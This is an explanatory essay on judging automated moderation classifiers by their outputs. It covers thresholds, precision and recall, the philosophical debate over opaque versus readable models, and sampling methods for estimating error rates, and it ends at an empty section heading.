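# Judging Black-Box Classifiers by Their Outputs: Measurement, Limits and Accountability in Automated Moderation

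## What a black-box classifier is and how a service uses one

A classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories. An email filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and not spam. A moderation classifier sorts posts, images, comments or whole accounts into those that break a service's rules and those that do not. A classifier is a black box to people who can see its inputs and outputs but not how it produces one from the other. The classifiers that large online services use to enforce their rules are black boxes to almost everyone they affect.

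Automated moderation began with spam filters and keyword blacklists, followed by hash matching and then the machine-learning systems that Facebook described in 2017, according to EFF, an American digital-rights group. Hash matching turns a known image or video into a short string of characters and searches new uploads for the same string or a close one. It finds only copies of material that somebody has already identified, whereas a classifier can assess a post that nobody has seen before. In 2020 the pandemic cut the human moderation workforce just as social media use rose, so services relied more on software, and they still do. By June 2026, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of the review requests at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). The company aimed to reach 90% or more in some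 categories of violation by the end of the year.

The vendor is the company that supplies a classifier, and the deployer is the service that uses it to make decisions. Meta is both because it builds its own classifiers. Other services buy theirs from a commercial supplier, so the classifier may be a black box even to the deployer. Users write posts, report other people's posts and are affected by the decisions. An auditor, who may work inside or outside the company, checks the system against stated criteria. A regulator can compel the company to disclose information or make changes.

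### Fitting, and two kinds of opacity

Nobody writes a moderation classifier as a list of rules. Engineers start from a set of posts that people have already labelled as violating or allowed, and from a model, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. The formula takes in a post, converted to numbers, and produces a score. At first the scores are useless. A training program compares each score with the label, computes a penalty for the mismatch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times over. That is fitting, or training. If $f_w(x)$ is the score that a model with weights $w$ gives to post $x$, and $y$ is 1 for a violating post and 0 for an allowed one, fitting searches for weights that make the average penalty $L$ over $n$ labelled examples small:

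$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The service's written policy on hate speech, for example, affects this expression only through the labels, which also reflect the labellers' mistakes and disagreements.

Meta (2022) says that some of its teams build general models that recognise what is in a photo or interpret text, and that other teams build narrower models on top of them to predict, for example, whether a post is hate speech. Human reviewers' later decisions then become new training examples. Language models work somewhat differently, because a service can give them the rule in words and ask whether a post breaks it. Their weights are still fitted to data, in this case a far larger body of text, so they are no easier to read.

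*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two possible reasons why outsiders cannot see how a classifier works. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it may be proprietary. A model can have either property without the other. If a company published every weight of a large neural network, the model would no longer be secret, but readers could not tell from millions of numbers why it made its decisions. They would at least know what information the model uses and what form it takes. Rudin's example of the opposite case is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Her evidence suggests that it is fairly simple, yet outsiders may be unable even to run it on test cases. She also notes that companies have a reason to make secret models complicated, because rivals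 can easily reconstruct simple ones.

Moderation classifiers at the large services are usually opaque in both ways. The services also have a reason for secrecy unrelated to profit, since a spammer who knows which signals the software uses can avoid them.

### From upload to appeal

When a user uploads a photograph with a caption, a matching system typically checks it first against material that the service has already judged to be in violation. Matching works well at high volume but handles small edits poorly. Meta gives the example of a misleading public-health headline, a screenshot of that headline, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. The software will remove the accurate version if the match is too loose and miss the screenshot if it is too strict.

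If nothing matches, one or more classifiers score the post. In the example that Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses, a score of 0.75 means a 75% likelihood that an email is spam. A score is not yet a decision. To get one, somebody at the service has to choose a threshold, the score above which the service acts. In Meta's system the classifier only predicts, and separate enforcement software determines whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or pass it to a human reviewer. Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, describes hate-speech classifiers that work with two thresholds, a lower one for sending a post to a reviewer and a very high one for automatic removal. With score $s$ and thresholds $t_1 < t_2$, the rule is:

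$$
\text{action}(s)=\begin{cases}
\text{remove} & \text{if } s \ge t_2\\
\text{send to human review} & \text{if } t_1 \le s < t_2\\
\text{leave up} & \text{if } s < t_1
\end{cases}
$$

The deployer chooses the thresholds, which are not part of the fitted model, so two services could run identical weights and moderate quite differently. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", a change that needs no retraining.

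Besides removing or demoting a post, a service can cover it with a warning screen that the viewer has to click through. Meta, which sorts its actions into "remove, reduce and inform", counts such screens under "inform". Kayyali explains that a service is likely to take down child sexual abuse material at once, share its hash with the American clearing house for such cases and suspend the account.

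According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, most removals happen automatically, often before anyone has seen the post. Posts that need human review go into a queue, which Meta orders by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. This makes sense for triage, but it means reviewers mostly see posts that the software already suspected or that other users reported. The posts they judge are therefore a poor sample of what people post in general.

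In the last step, the service normally notifies the user that it has acted, and the user can appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, promises that users can still appeal and that people make the final decision on appeals about disabled accounts. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Both could be true if software screens appeals before people see them, but a user whose appeal fails has no obvious way to tell whether a person reviewed it.

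### Counting right and wrong decisions

Scoring a classifier requires a reference label, which is a judgement, usually made by a human reviewer, of what the right answer was. Comparing this label with the classifier's decision gives four possible outcomes. In the names of these outcomes, "positive" means only that the classifier flagged the post.

| | Label: breaks the rules | Label: allowed |
|---|---|---|
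| **Classifier flags the post** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP), or over-moderation |
| **Classifier does not flag it** | False negative (FN), or under-moderation | True negative (TN) |

Let the abbreviations stand for the number of posts in each cell. The standard measures, which Google sets out in its guidance for developers, are then ratios of these counts. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that agree with the label:

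$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged posts that did break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flagged:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The false positive rate is the share of posts that follow the rules but are flagged by the classifier, out of all posts that follow the rules. Prevalence is the share of all posts that break the rules, and it does not depend on the classifier.

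$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad\qquad \text{prevalence}=\frac{TP+FN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse, because both count allowed posts that the classifier wrongly flagged. They divide by different things. Precision looks at the flagged posts and asks how many deserved it, while the false positive rate looks at all the innocent posts and asks how many got caught. Prevalence connects them. Writing $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $\pi$ for prevalence, the true positives make up a share $r\pi$ of all posts and the false positives a share $f(1-\pi)$, so that

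$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

If $r$ and $f$ stay fixed, precision falls as violations become rarer. The precision a vendor measured on one set of posts may therefore not hold for a deployer whose users break the rules more or less often.

Accuracy is also misleading when few posts break the rules, because a program that never flags anything then has a nearly perfect accuracy of $1-\pi$. Google advises developers to avoid the measure for such imbalanced data. The word is also ambiguous in public debate. Kayyali warns that a platform could tell a lawmaker its classifier is "99% accurate" and mean any of several measures.

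All of these figures except prevalence also depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold never adds flagged posts, so recall and the false positive rate fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, though Google cautions that it may not. It can fall if the posts that are no longer flagged are mostly real violations. Whoever sets the threshold decides, knowingly or not, how many wrongly removed jokes are acceptable for each threat taken down, because the formulas don't settle that tradeoff.

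### Who can see what

Software engineers have long judged programs by their outputs, a practice called black-box testing. The tester runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results against a specification, without reading the code. Moderation has only a loose specification or none, since no document settles in advance whether a particular joke is harassment.

How much an outsider can learn about a classifier depends on their access to it. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal computations, and retrain it experimentally. Grey-box access falls between the two and shows the auditor some of the internals. Outside-the-box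 access covers material around the model, such as training data, documentation, source code, deployment details and the company's own test results. It is not a stronger or weaker version of the other kinds, because it does not let an auditor run test posts but can provide information that the weights may not, such as the instructions given to labellers.

Definitions of white-box access vary slightly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure, whereas Casper and colleagues class them as outside-the-box access. It also treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

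An ordinary user has less than that. Someone whose photograph disappears after posting sees only the result of the whole pipeline, and can't tell whether the matching system, the classifier, the threshold or a human reviewer was responsible. Casper and colleagues similarly object that black-box audits in general don't let the auditor study a system's components separately.

How often a classifier is right and how it decides are therefore separate questions. Black-box access can be enough to answer the first, by comparing a sample of decisions with reference labels. Answering the second requires evidence about the weights, the training data or the instructions, or careful inference from experiments. Meta told the *Financial Times* that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. If those figures are right, they help answer the first question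 but not the second.

Wallace recounts two episodes from October 2026 that show that these questions are separate in practice. On October 17 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action that encouraged early voting. Meta admitted the mistake. A company spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day blamed security software that had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts. Outsiders could know that the decision was wrong, but they had only Meta's word for the reason, and Meta's explanation changed overnight.

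In Brazil, President Lula's re-election campaign accused Meta of restricting his accounts, and the electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally. Meta blamed technical errors. The electoral prosecutor's office replied that the errors varied by candidate, which it thought hard to reconcile with Meta's explanation, and that Meta had still not explained, as required, how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. The pattern in the outputs gave prosecutors grounds for suspicion, but only Meta could supply the explanation they needed to establish the cause.

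## Why some hold that measured results are enough

Some statisticians and philosophers think people can have good grounds for trusting a classifier without knowing how it works. They ask for a good record on new cases, and note that people accept many drugs, and most human experts, for much the same reason. The argument comes from work on pollution forecasts, hospital patients and computer simulations. Hardly any of its proponents were thinking about moderation, and some parts of the argument apply to it better than others.

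### Accuracy on unseen cases

Breiman (2001), a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, gave the best-known statement of this view in *Statistical Modeling*. He divided his profession into two cultures. Members of the larger one, 98% of statisticians by his estimate, assume a particular formula for how nature produces the data, fit its parameters and draw conclusions from the fitted model. Members of the other treat nature as a black box that turns inputs $x$ into responses $y$. They look for any function that predicts $y$ well and judge a model by its accuracy on a test set.

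A test set consists of labelled examples that the fitting program never sees. Without one, a flexible model can more or less memorise its training examples and score superbly on them while being useless on anything new. With $m$ test examples, the estimated error rate is

$$\widehat{\text{err}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i\neq y_i\big]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer for example $i$, $y_i$ is the correct one, and each term is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The formula makes no reference to the inside of the model.

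Breiman used the method in two consulting jobs. In the first, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to detect chlorine in compounds from their mass spectra, which are quick and cheap to measure. He had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 for testing. He eventually built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that was right 95% of the time both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The second job was to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead from more than 450 weather variables. He fitted the model to five years of data and tested it on the next two. It raised too many false alarms, and he considered the project a failure.

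Breiman had two reasons for not relying on a readable model instead. He called the first the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. Quite different models often have nearly the same error rate, so a convincing explanation drawn from one model is often only one of many. He once fitted a small neural network to the same data 100 times, starting from different random weights, and got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate but gave different pictures of the data.

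His second reason was that more readable models tend to be less accurate. A single decision tree is easy to follow, unlike a random forest, in which perhaps 100 trees vote. But on a standard set of letters of the alphabet, the forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4%, though on diabetes data it cut it only from 25.3% to 24.2%. Readable models can also mislead. For 155 hepatitis patients, a logistic regression, the kind of formula doctors are used to reading, wrongly predicted death or survival 17.4% of the time. Predicting that every patient would survive would have been wrong 20.6% of the time. Two variables were the most important according to the regression's coefficients. A random forest was wrong only 12.3% of the time, and two different variables were the most important in it.

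He still cared about how things work. His advice was to go for accuracy first and "then try to understand why". To find out which variables mattered, he scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much the error rate rose. In principle, this requires only black-box access and some labelled examples.

In a reply published alongside the article, the British statistician D. R. Cox conceded, with some reluctance, that a purely empirical black box may be best when the future resembles the data, as in real-time flood forecasting. But he added that people often want predictions for quite different conditions, such as the course of a new epidemic, and that these become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, objected that conditions change after a model is tested. Breiman agreed with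 Hoadley and said that one should then collect data in the new setting and rebuild the model with it.

That is a fair answer, but it is hard to rely on in moderation. The theory behind test-set accuracy assumes that every case, past or future, comes independently from the same source. Spammers break that assumption deliberately, and ordinary users break it by accident whenever they invent slang. A moderation classifier's measured error rate therefore goes out of date, and nobody can predict how fast.

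### Medicine without mechanisms

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London extended Breiman's argument for better predictions to medicine, where a wrong prediction can kill. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without being sure why it helps. Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise. London concluded that where causal knowledge is patchy, as in much of medicine, a careful test of what a treatment or model achieves is worth more than an explanation of how it works. Insisting on a readable but less accurate model means accepting missed diagnoses.

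His conditions are strict, and people who borrow the argument tend to leave them out. A model should be used only for the specific tasks on which it has been validated, just as a drug is approved for specific conditions. Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real patients, then compare it with current practice in trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Hospitals should keep checking it after that.

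The standard counterexample comes from Caruana and colleagues, who in 2015 described a set of models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it had learned from the data that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed a bed could have sent home the patients who needed one most. Caruana and colleagues preferred a somewhat less accurate model that they could read, because they could find the asthma term and correct it.

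London replied that the model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who dies under standard care. The mistake would be to use it to predict who would die without treatment, for which nobody had validated it. He is right, but somebody still has to notice the difference. More testing on the same hospital's records would not have helped, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so the model's misleading predictions for them would have been scored as correct. A trial in which the model decided admissions might have exposed the problem, but reading the model could reveal it without putting patients at risk.

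A similar gap exists in moderation. If a service trains a classifier on posts that reviewers removed after complaints, the classifier learns partly what breaks the rules and partly whom other users tend to report. If the service then tests it on more decisions of the same kind, both will raise its score.

### What a reliable process justifies

London's argument leaves open what a good record justifies believing about the next case. Durán and Formanek (2018) took up that problem in *Grounds for trust* for computer simulations, which run through far more steps than any person could check in a lifetime. If a belief were justified only when someone had checked every step behind it, scientists could not justifiably believe the results of most simulations.

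Durán and Formanek's solution adapts reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of a reliable espresso machine, where one good cup makes it likely that the next will be good too, rather than being a matter of luck. Under Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a proposition about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation. They think that much of this extends to other uses of computers, provided suitable methods exist for establishing reliability.

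Applied to moderation, the belief in question is usually "this flagged post breaks the rules". The share of such beliefs that are true is the classifier's precision, not its accuracy. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of allowed posts. If one post in ten breaks the rules, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.01\times 0.9}\approx 0.91$$

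On the second service, where one post in a thousand is a violation, the same classifier has a precision of about 0.08, so about eleven flags in twelve are mistakes. A moderator who trusts a flag on the first service, though, will usually be right. A classifier can therefore be called reliable only for a particular stream of posts at a particular threshold.

In Goldman's original theory, a process can justify beliefs even if nobody knows that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lax for science. They argue that a researcher who relies on a method must be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the method's history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own. Validation compares results with observations of the world, much as a moderation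 service can compare decisions with reference labels. Verification checks that a program faithfully carries out a mathematical model, so it has no real counterpart in moderation, where no such model of harassment exists. Robustness analysis asks whether differently built models agree on a result. A service could try that on its hardest posts, though equally accurate models may have learned rather different things, which is known as the Rashomon effect.

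The demand for reasons matters a great deal when a classifier is secret. A company's engineers may have excellent evidence that their system is reliable, but the person whose post it removed has only the company's assurance, which on this theory is a poor substitute. The theory therefore gives outsiders grounds for asking to see the test results, even though it does not require them to understand how the classifier works.

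### The case for readable models

Rudin rejects the assumption made so far that opaque models are generally more accurate than simple ones. When the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences, she finds that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones once the analyst has prepared the data carefully. In her best-known example, a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and past offences predicts reoffending in data from Florida about as accurately as COMPAS.

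She also draws a different conclusion from the Rashomon effect than Breiman did. He inferred from the multitude of good models that any one model's account of the data deserves little trust. Rudin argues that, with so many good models, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read, so it is worth searching for. She also objects to the usual compromise of keeping the black box and attaching a second, simpler model to "explain" it. An explanation that matched the original everywhere would make the original unnecessary, and one that doesn't match is sometimes wrong.

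This dispute predates the current software. In 2001 Hoadley reported that Fair, Isaac's credit scores had long been both accurate and readable, and Breiman replied that the company was an exception. He described a computer scientist who managed money with large neural networks and explained them to clients by fitting small decision trees to the networks' inputs and outputs. "Keeps them happy!" the man told him. Breiman meant the story to show that interpretability is a secondary goal, but it is also an example of the practice Rudin objects to, explaining a black box after the fact with a simpler model.

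Rudin's argument is weakest for individual posts. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, support readable models where developers can build them, but note how difficult this is for text and images, which don't come in meaningful columns. A keyword blacklist is about as readable as a text classifier can be, but it cannot distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes one. Her argument looks more promising for decisions about whole accounts, because an account's age, its posting rate and the number of complaints against it are the sort of columns she has in mind. Meta's first explanation for suspending the No Kings account referred to rates of that kind. A service might not want to publish a readable model for these decisions, but it could show it to an auditor.

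Readability also matters when people review a classifier's decisions. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it hinders the development of models that work on new patients, or good joint decisions by clinicians and machines. A moderator who isn't told why a post was flagged is in a similar position to a clinician using an opaque model. The moderator cannot tell when to overrule the classifier, so even an accurate one may do less good than its error rate suggests.

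### Whether people meet the same standard

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so it is impossible to say whether a given technical feature provides it. She also argues that people mostly want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. For example, an auditor who suspects that a classifier treats one dialect more harshly than another can compare false positive rates for posts in the two dialects without examining the model's weights.

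Will Fleisher, a philosopher at Georgetown University, answers the charge of vagueness by defining interpretability and related terms by reference to understanding, which philosophers of science have long studied. This may well make the term clear enough to use, but it does not answer Krishnan's other point, which has to be judged separately for each purpose. For example, comparing error rates is enough to detect unequal treatment but not, as the Brazilian prosecutors found, to establish its cause.

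John Zerilli and three co-authors, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), suspect that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overrate how transparent people are. People can give reasons for their decisions, but they often put those reasons together afterwards. A lender may decide within seconds of meeting an applicant, and a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may then look for a precedent to support it. No court requires an account of the judge's brain activity. Zerilli and his co-authors think people should have some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but in terms of ordinary human reasons rather than the machine's inner workings. Zerilli's later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends simplified explanations even when they are not faithful to how a network computes its answer, which puts him directly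 at odds with Rudin.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (2024), accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but objects that they are opaque in a different way. The hidden workings of human minds are fairly uniform and change slowly, and people have long lived with them. Opaque software comes in many kinds, built from different data for different goals, and it changes quickly. A model may discriminate in new ways that are harder to see than the familiar ones of prejudiced people.

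This seems right, and it is a problem for the view that measured results are enough. Testers look for the errors they can think of. If a classifier makes an error that no human moderator would, a test designed around human mistakes can miss it, and because one classifier handles every post, it can repeat that error across all similar posts. Testing a random sample of decisions helps somewhat, since nobody has to guess the errors in advance, but the sample will contain few examples of a rare error.

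The comparison with people also depends on the software being better than they are. Psychologists have argued that demanding more transparency of inscrutable "yet more accurate" algorithms than of people may harm society. A writer for The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, replied that "yet more accurate" is an important qualifier and needs clear evidence. Meta's error figures for its language models would be such evidence if outsiders could check them.

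### Reasons owed to the person judged

A person affected by a decision may have a complaint even if the system's error rate is low enough to satisfy a regulator. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make decisions about others owe them consideration, and that using opaque systems sometimes violates this duty. They regard this as a weighty reason against using such systems. A user whose account was correctly suspended could still object that nobody had attended to the facts of her case, and a 95% accuracy rate would not show that anyone had.

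In the most recent reply on the other side, Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which actually moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They compare the review of an automated decision with a legal appeal. An American appeals court generally checks for errors in the reasons the trial judge gave, rather than trying to discover what went on in the judge's mind. In the same way, they argue, a patient near the bottom of the queue for a kidney needs to hear why the ordering is fair, given how urgently each patient needs the organ and how likely the transplant is to succeed. A printout of the factors that pushed a score down would not tell him that. They conclude that a model can be trusted without an explanation if it is reliable and its use is justifiable.

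That conclusion requires more than measured results, because an error rate cannot provide the moral justification. One of their examples also partly undermines their argument. They imagine a simple, fully readable algorithm for allocating organs that arbitrarily marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding it would destroy people's trust, which shows that understanding is not sufficient for trust. But people could object to the rule only because they could read it.

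This approach works fairly well for deleted posts. A moderator can quote the rule and point to the offending words without knowing anything about the classifier, and the user can dispute both. It works less well for suspensions for suspicious behaviour, where there may be no sentence to point to, only a pattern of activity that the service would rather not describe. Broad rules weaken the approach further, because a moderator asked to justify a removal after the fact can nearly always find a rule that fits.

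### How far the comparison with drugs carries

The argument from medicine is the most intuitively persuasive of these, but it fits moderation awkwardly. A randomised drug trial assigns patients to treatment by chance, so that a difference in recovery can be attributed to the drug. An accuracy test only checks whether decisions agree with labels, so a random sample of posts is enough. It cannot show that removing those posts reduced harassment, which is the kind of effect London wanted trials of medical models to measure. A service could run an experiment by acting on a random half of its borderline posts, but users whose posts fall in different halves talk to each other, which makes the comparison less clear.

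Trials also need an outcome that everyone accepts. Death is a very clear outcome, whereas reviewers often disagree about whether a joke is harassment. But some trial outcomes are subjective too, such as the pain that patients report in trials of painkillers, and some moderation decisions are clear, since few people would argue over a post that sells counterfeit pills.

The third difference, probably the most serious, is that a moderation classifier may have new weights, a new threshold or new rules to enforce by next month, whereas a paracetamol tablet contains the same molecule this year as last year. Each change to the classifier makes the old test results less informative. Perhaps the closest thing in medicine is an antibiotic, which becomes less effective as bacteria adapt to it, though its formula stays the same.

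Babic and colleagues observe that people trust paracetamol, whose mechanism is still not fully understood, because they trust the system that tests and approves medicines. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration would count for little, they add, if the public thought the agency had no interest in patients' safety. A large service, by contrast, commonly builds its own classifier, chooses the test and announces the score. Medical models also differ in that a doctor usually decides how to use their output. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks explanations. Most of Meta's removals are automatic, so the case against autonomous systems applies to them, although a deleted post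 is rarely as serious as a wrong diagnosis.

The continual re-testing that London asked for is far easier in moderation than in a hospital. A drug trial may need years to recruit its patients, while a large service makes millions of decisions a day and could have people check a few thousand of last week's decisions within days. It can also correct many of its mistakes by restoring the post. The hard part is choosing which posts to check and whose judgement to check them against.

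## Estimating error rates from a live stream of posts

Imagine a service whose users publish 10 million posts a day, 50,000 of which break its rules. Its classifier removes 40,000 posts, 38,000 of them correctly. Subtraction fills in the rest of the day's results:

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Removed** | 38,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| **Left up** | 12,000 | 9,948,000 | 9,960,000 |
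| **Total** | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |

If 50,000 of 10 million posts break the rules, and a system removes 40,000 posts, 38,000 of them correctly, its precision is 38,000 out of 40,000, or 95%, and its recall is 38,000 out of 50,000, or 76%. Its accuracy is 99.86%, but a system that removed nothing would still be 99.5% accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) interprets the "accuracy" that the EU law requires platforms to report as precision and recall rather than plain accuracy.

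Nobody at a real service sees this table in full. The software records what it removes, so the row totals are in the logs, but people have to judge posts to fill in the columns. At 30 seconds a post, judging one day's posts would take more than 10,000 people a full working day, so the service judges a sample and infers the rest.

### Sampling the removed posts

To estimate precision, the service draws 1,000 posts at random from the 40,000 it removed and has reviewers judge them afresh. They should find about 950 violations, though the luck of the draw might make it 941 one day and 957 the next. If $\hat p$ is the share of violations in a sample of $n$ posts, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

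$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.95 \pm 0.0135$$

or roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. The "95%" describes the method. If the service repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in every 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true precision. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of removals, so 1,000 posts would do nearly as well for a service that removed 40 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many posts. The interval also covers only the day that supplied the sample.

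Meta's *Precision* describes essentially this procedure: reviewers relabel samples of the content that the company acted on, and the result is reported with a 95% range. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026 they were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The company also said of its first result that about one removal in ten was a mistake, but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts were removed in error. Both statements can be true, and the second always sounds better because it is a share of all posts rather than of removals. In the example, one removal in 20 is wrong but only one post in 5,000 is wrongly removed, mainly because the classifier leaves nearly everything alone.

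A high overall precision can also hide a low precision for one kind of violation. Suppose that 36,000 of the 40,000 removals are for spam, with a precision of 97%, and 4,000 are for harassment, with a precision of 77%. There are 1,080 mistakes in the first group and 920 in the second, so the overall precision is 95%. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain only about 100 for harassment, so the estimate of harassment precision would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, the company measures precision separately for different kinds of violation, uses each figure and the number of removals of that kind to estimate the mistakes, and adds them up. Where it has too few samples for one kind, it uses the precision of a broader group. That is reasonable for estimating the total, but the precision used for the least common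 violations may come mostly from reviews of other kinds.

### Looking for misses

Recall is much harder to estimate, because the missed violations are somewhere among 9.96 million posts that the classifier left up. Reviewers who check 10,000 of these at random will find about 12 violations. Each sampled post stands for 996 others like it, so 12 violations imply about 12,000 misses. If $R$ is the number of removals, $\hat p$ the estimated precision, $N$ the number of posts left up and $\hat m$ the share of violations in the sample from them, the estimate is

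$$\widehat{\text{recall}}=\frac{R\hat p}{R\hat p+N\hat m}=\frac{38{,}000}{38{,}000+12{,}000}=0.76$$

The recall estimate is imprecise because it rests on a count of only 12 violations. Another random sample might easily contain eight or 17, and the standard 95% interval around a count of 12 runs from about 6 to 21. Scaled up, that means between 6,200 and 20,900 misses, so recall could lie anywhere from about 65% to 86%. The uncertainty in the precision estimate adds almost nothing to this range. If a team retrained its classifier and saw measured recall rise from 72% to 80%, the rise would not be good evidence that the classifier had improved.

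To estimate recall to within two percentage points by simple random sampling, reviewers would have to judge about 265,000 posts, nearly all of them harmless.

### Stratified sampling

A better plan is to look harder where violations are likely. The classifier has already given every post a score, and a post that fell just short of the removal threshold is far more likely to be a violation than one with a score near zero. In stratified sampling, the service divides the posts into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose the 9.96 million posts left up divide as follows:

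| Score | Posts | Violations among them | Posts checked | Violations found (expected) | Posts that each checked post represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60,000 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 | 15 | 300 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 1,500 | 6,000 | 1 | 1,500 |

Reviewers still check 10,000 posts but now find about 116 violations instead of 12. They cannot simply divide 116 by 10,000, because they deliberately checked too many suspicious posts. Doing so would imply more than 115,000 misses and a recall of about 25%. Each violation has to count for the number of posts it represents. If stratum $h$ holds $N_h$ posts and reviewers find $x_h$ violations among the $n_h$ they check, the estimated number of misses is

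$$\hat M=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{x_h}{n_h}=60\times 100+300\times 15+1{,}500\times 1=12{,}000$$

The estimate is the same on average, but the interval for recall shrinks to roughly 71% to 82% for the same amount of work. In a simulation, Wei and colleagues likewise found that stratified sampling with trained classifiers estimates recall efficiently.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a version without fixed strata that runs every day at Pinterest, the image-sharing service. Each item $j$ gets a weight based on its views $C_j$ and its risk score $s_j$:

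$$w_j=C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon)$$

The chance of drawing an item is proportional to its weight, and the analysts later divide each result by that chance. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly the sample favours popular and suspicious items. The small constant $\epsilon$ gives even an item with a score near zero some chance of selection. Without it, the estimate would leave out the violations that the scoring model rates least suspicious. Adding the scores raised the share of violations in the samples by six to 11 times in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone. A poor scoring model widens the interval, but the reweighting keeps the estimate right on average.

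The estimate is least reliable in the low stratum. In the example, reviewers check 6,000 low-scoring posts and expect to find one violation. On more than a third of days they will find none, and the estimate of missed violations in that stratum will be zero. If they find three, it will be 4,500. Violating posts that use new slang will also fall in this stratum, because the classifier doesn't recognise the slang and gives them low scores. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, reports that YouTube adjusts for such changes by resetting its sample sizes every day, using the violation rates it found in each stratum over the previous 90 days. He suggested that 30 days might be better when rates are changing quickly.

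All of this requires access to the company's logs. Outsiders cannot randomly sample posts that have already disappeared, so they must use other methods.

### Why appeals are a poor substitute

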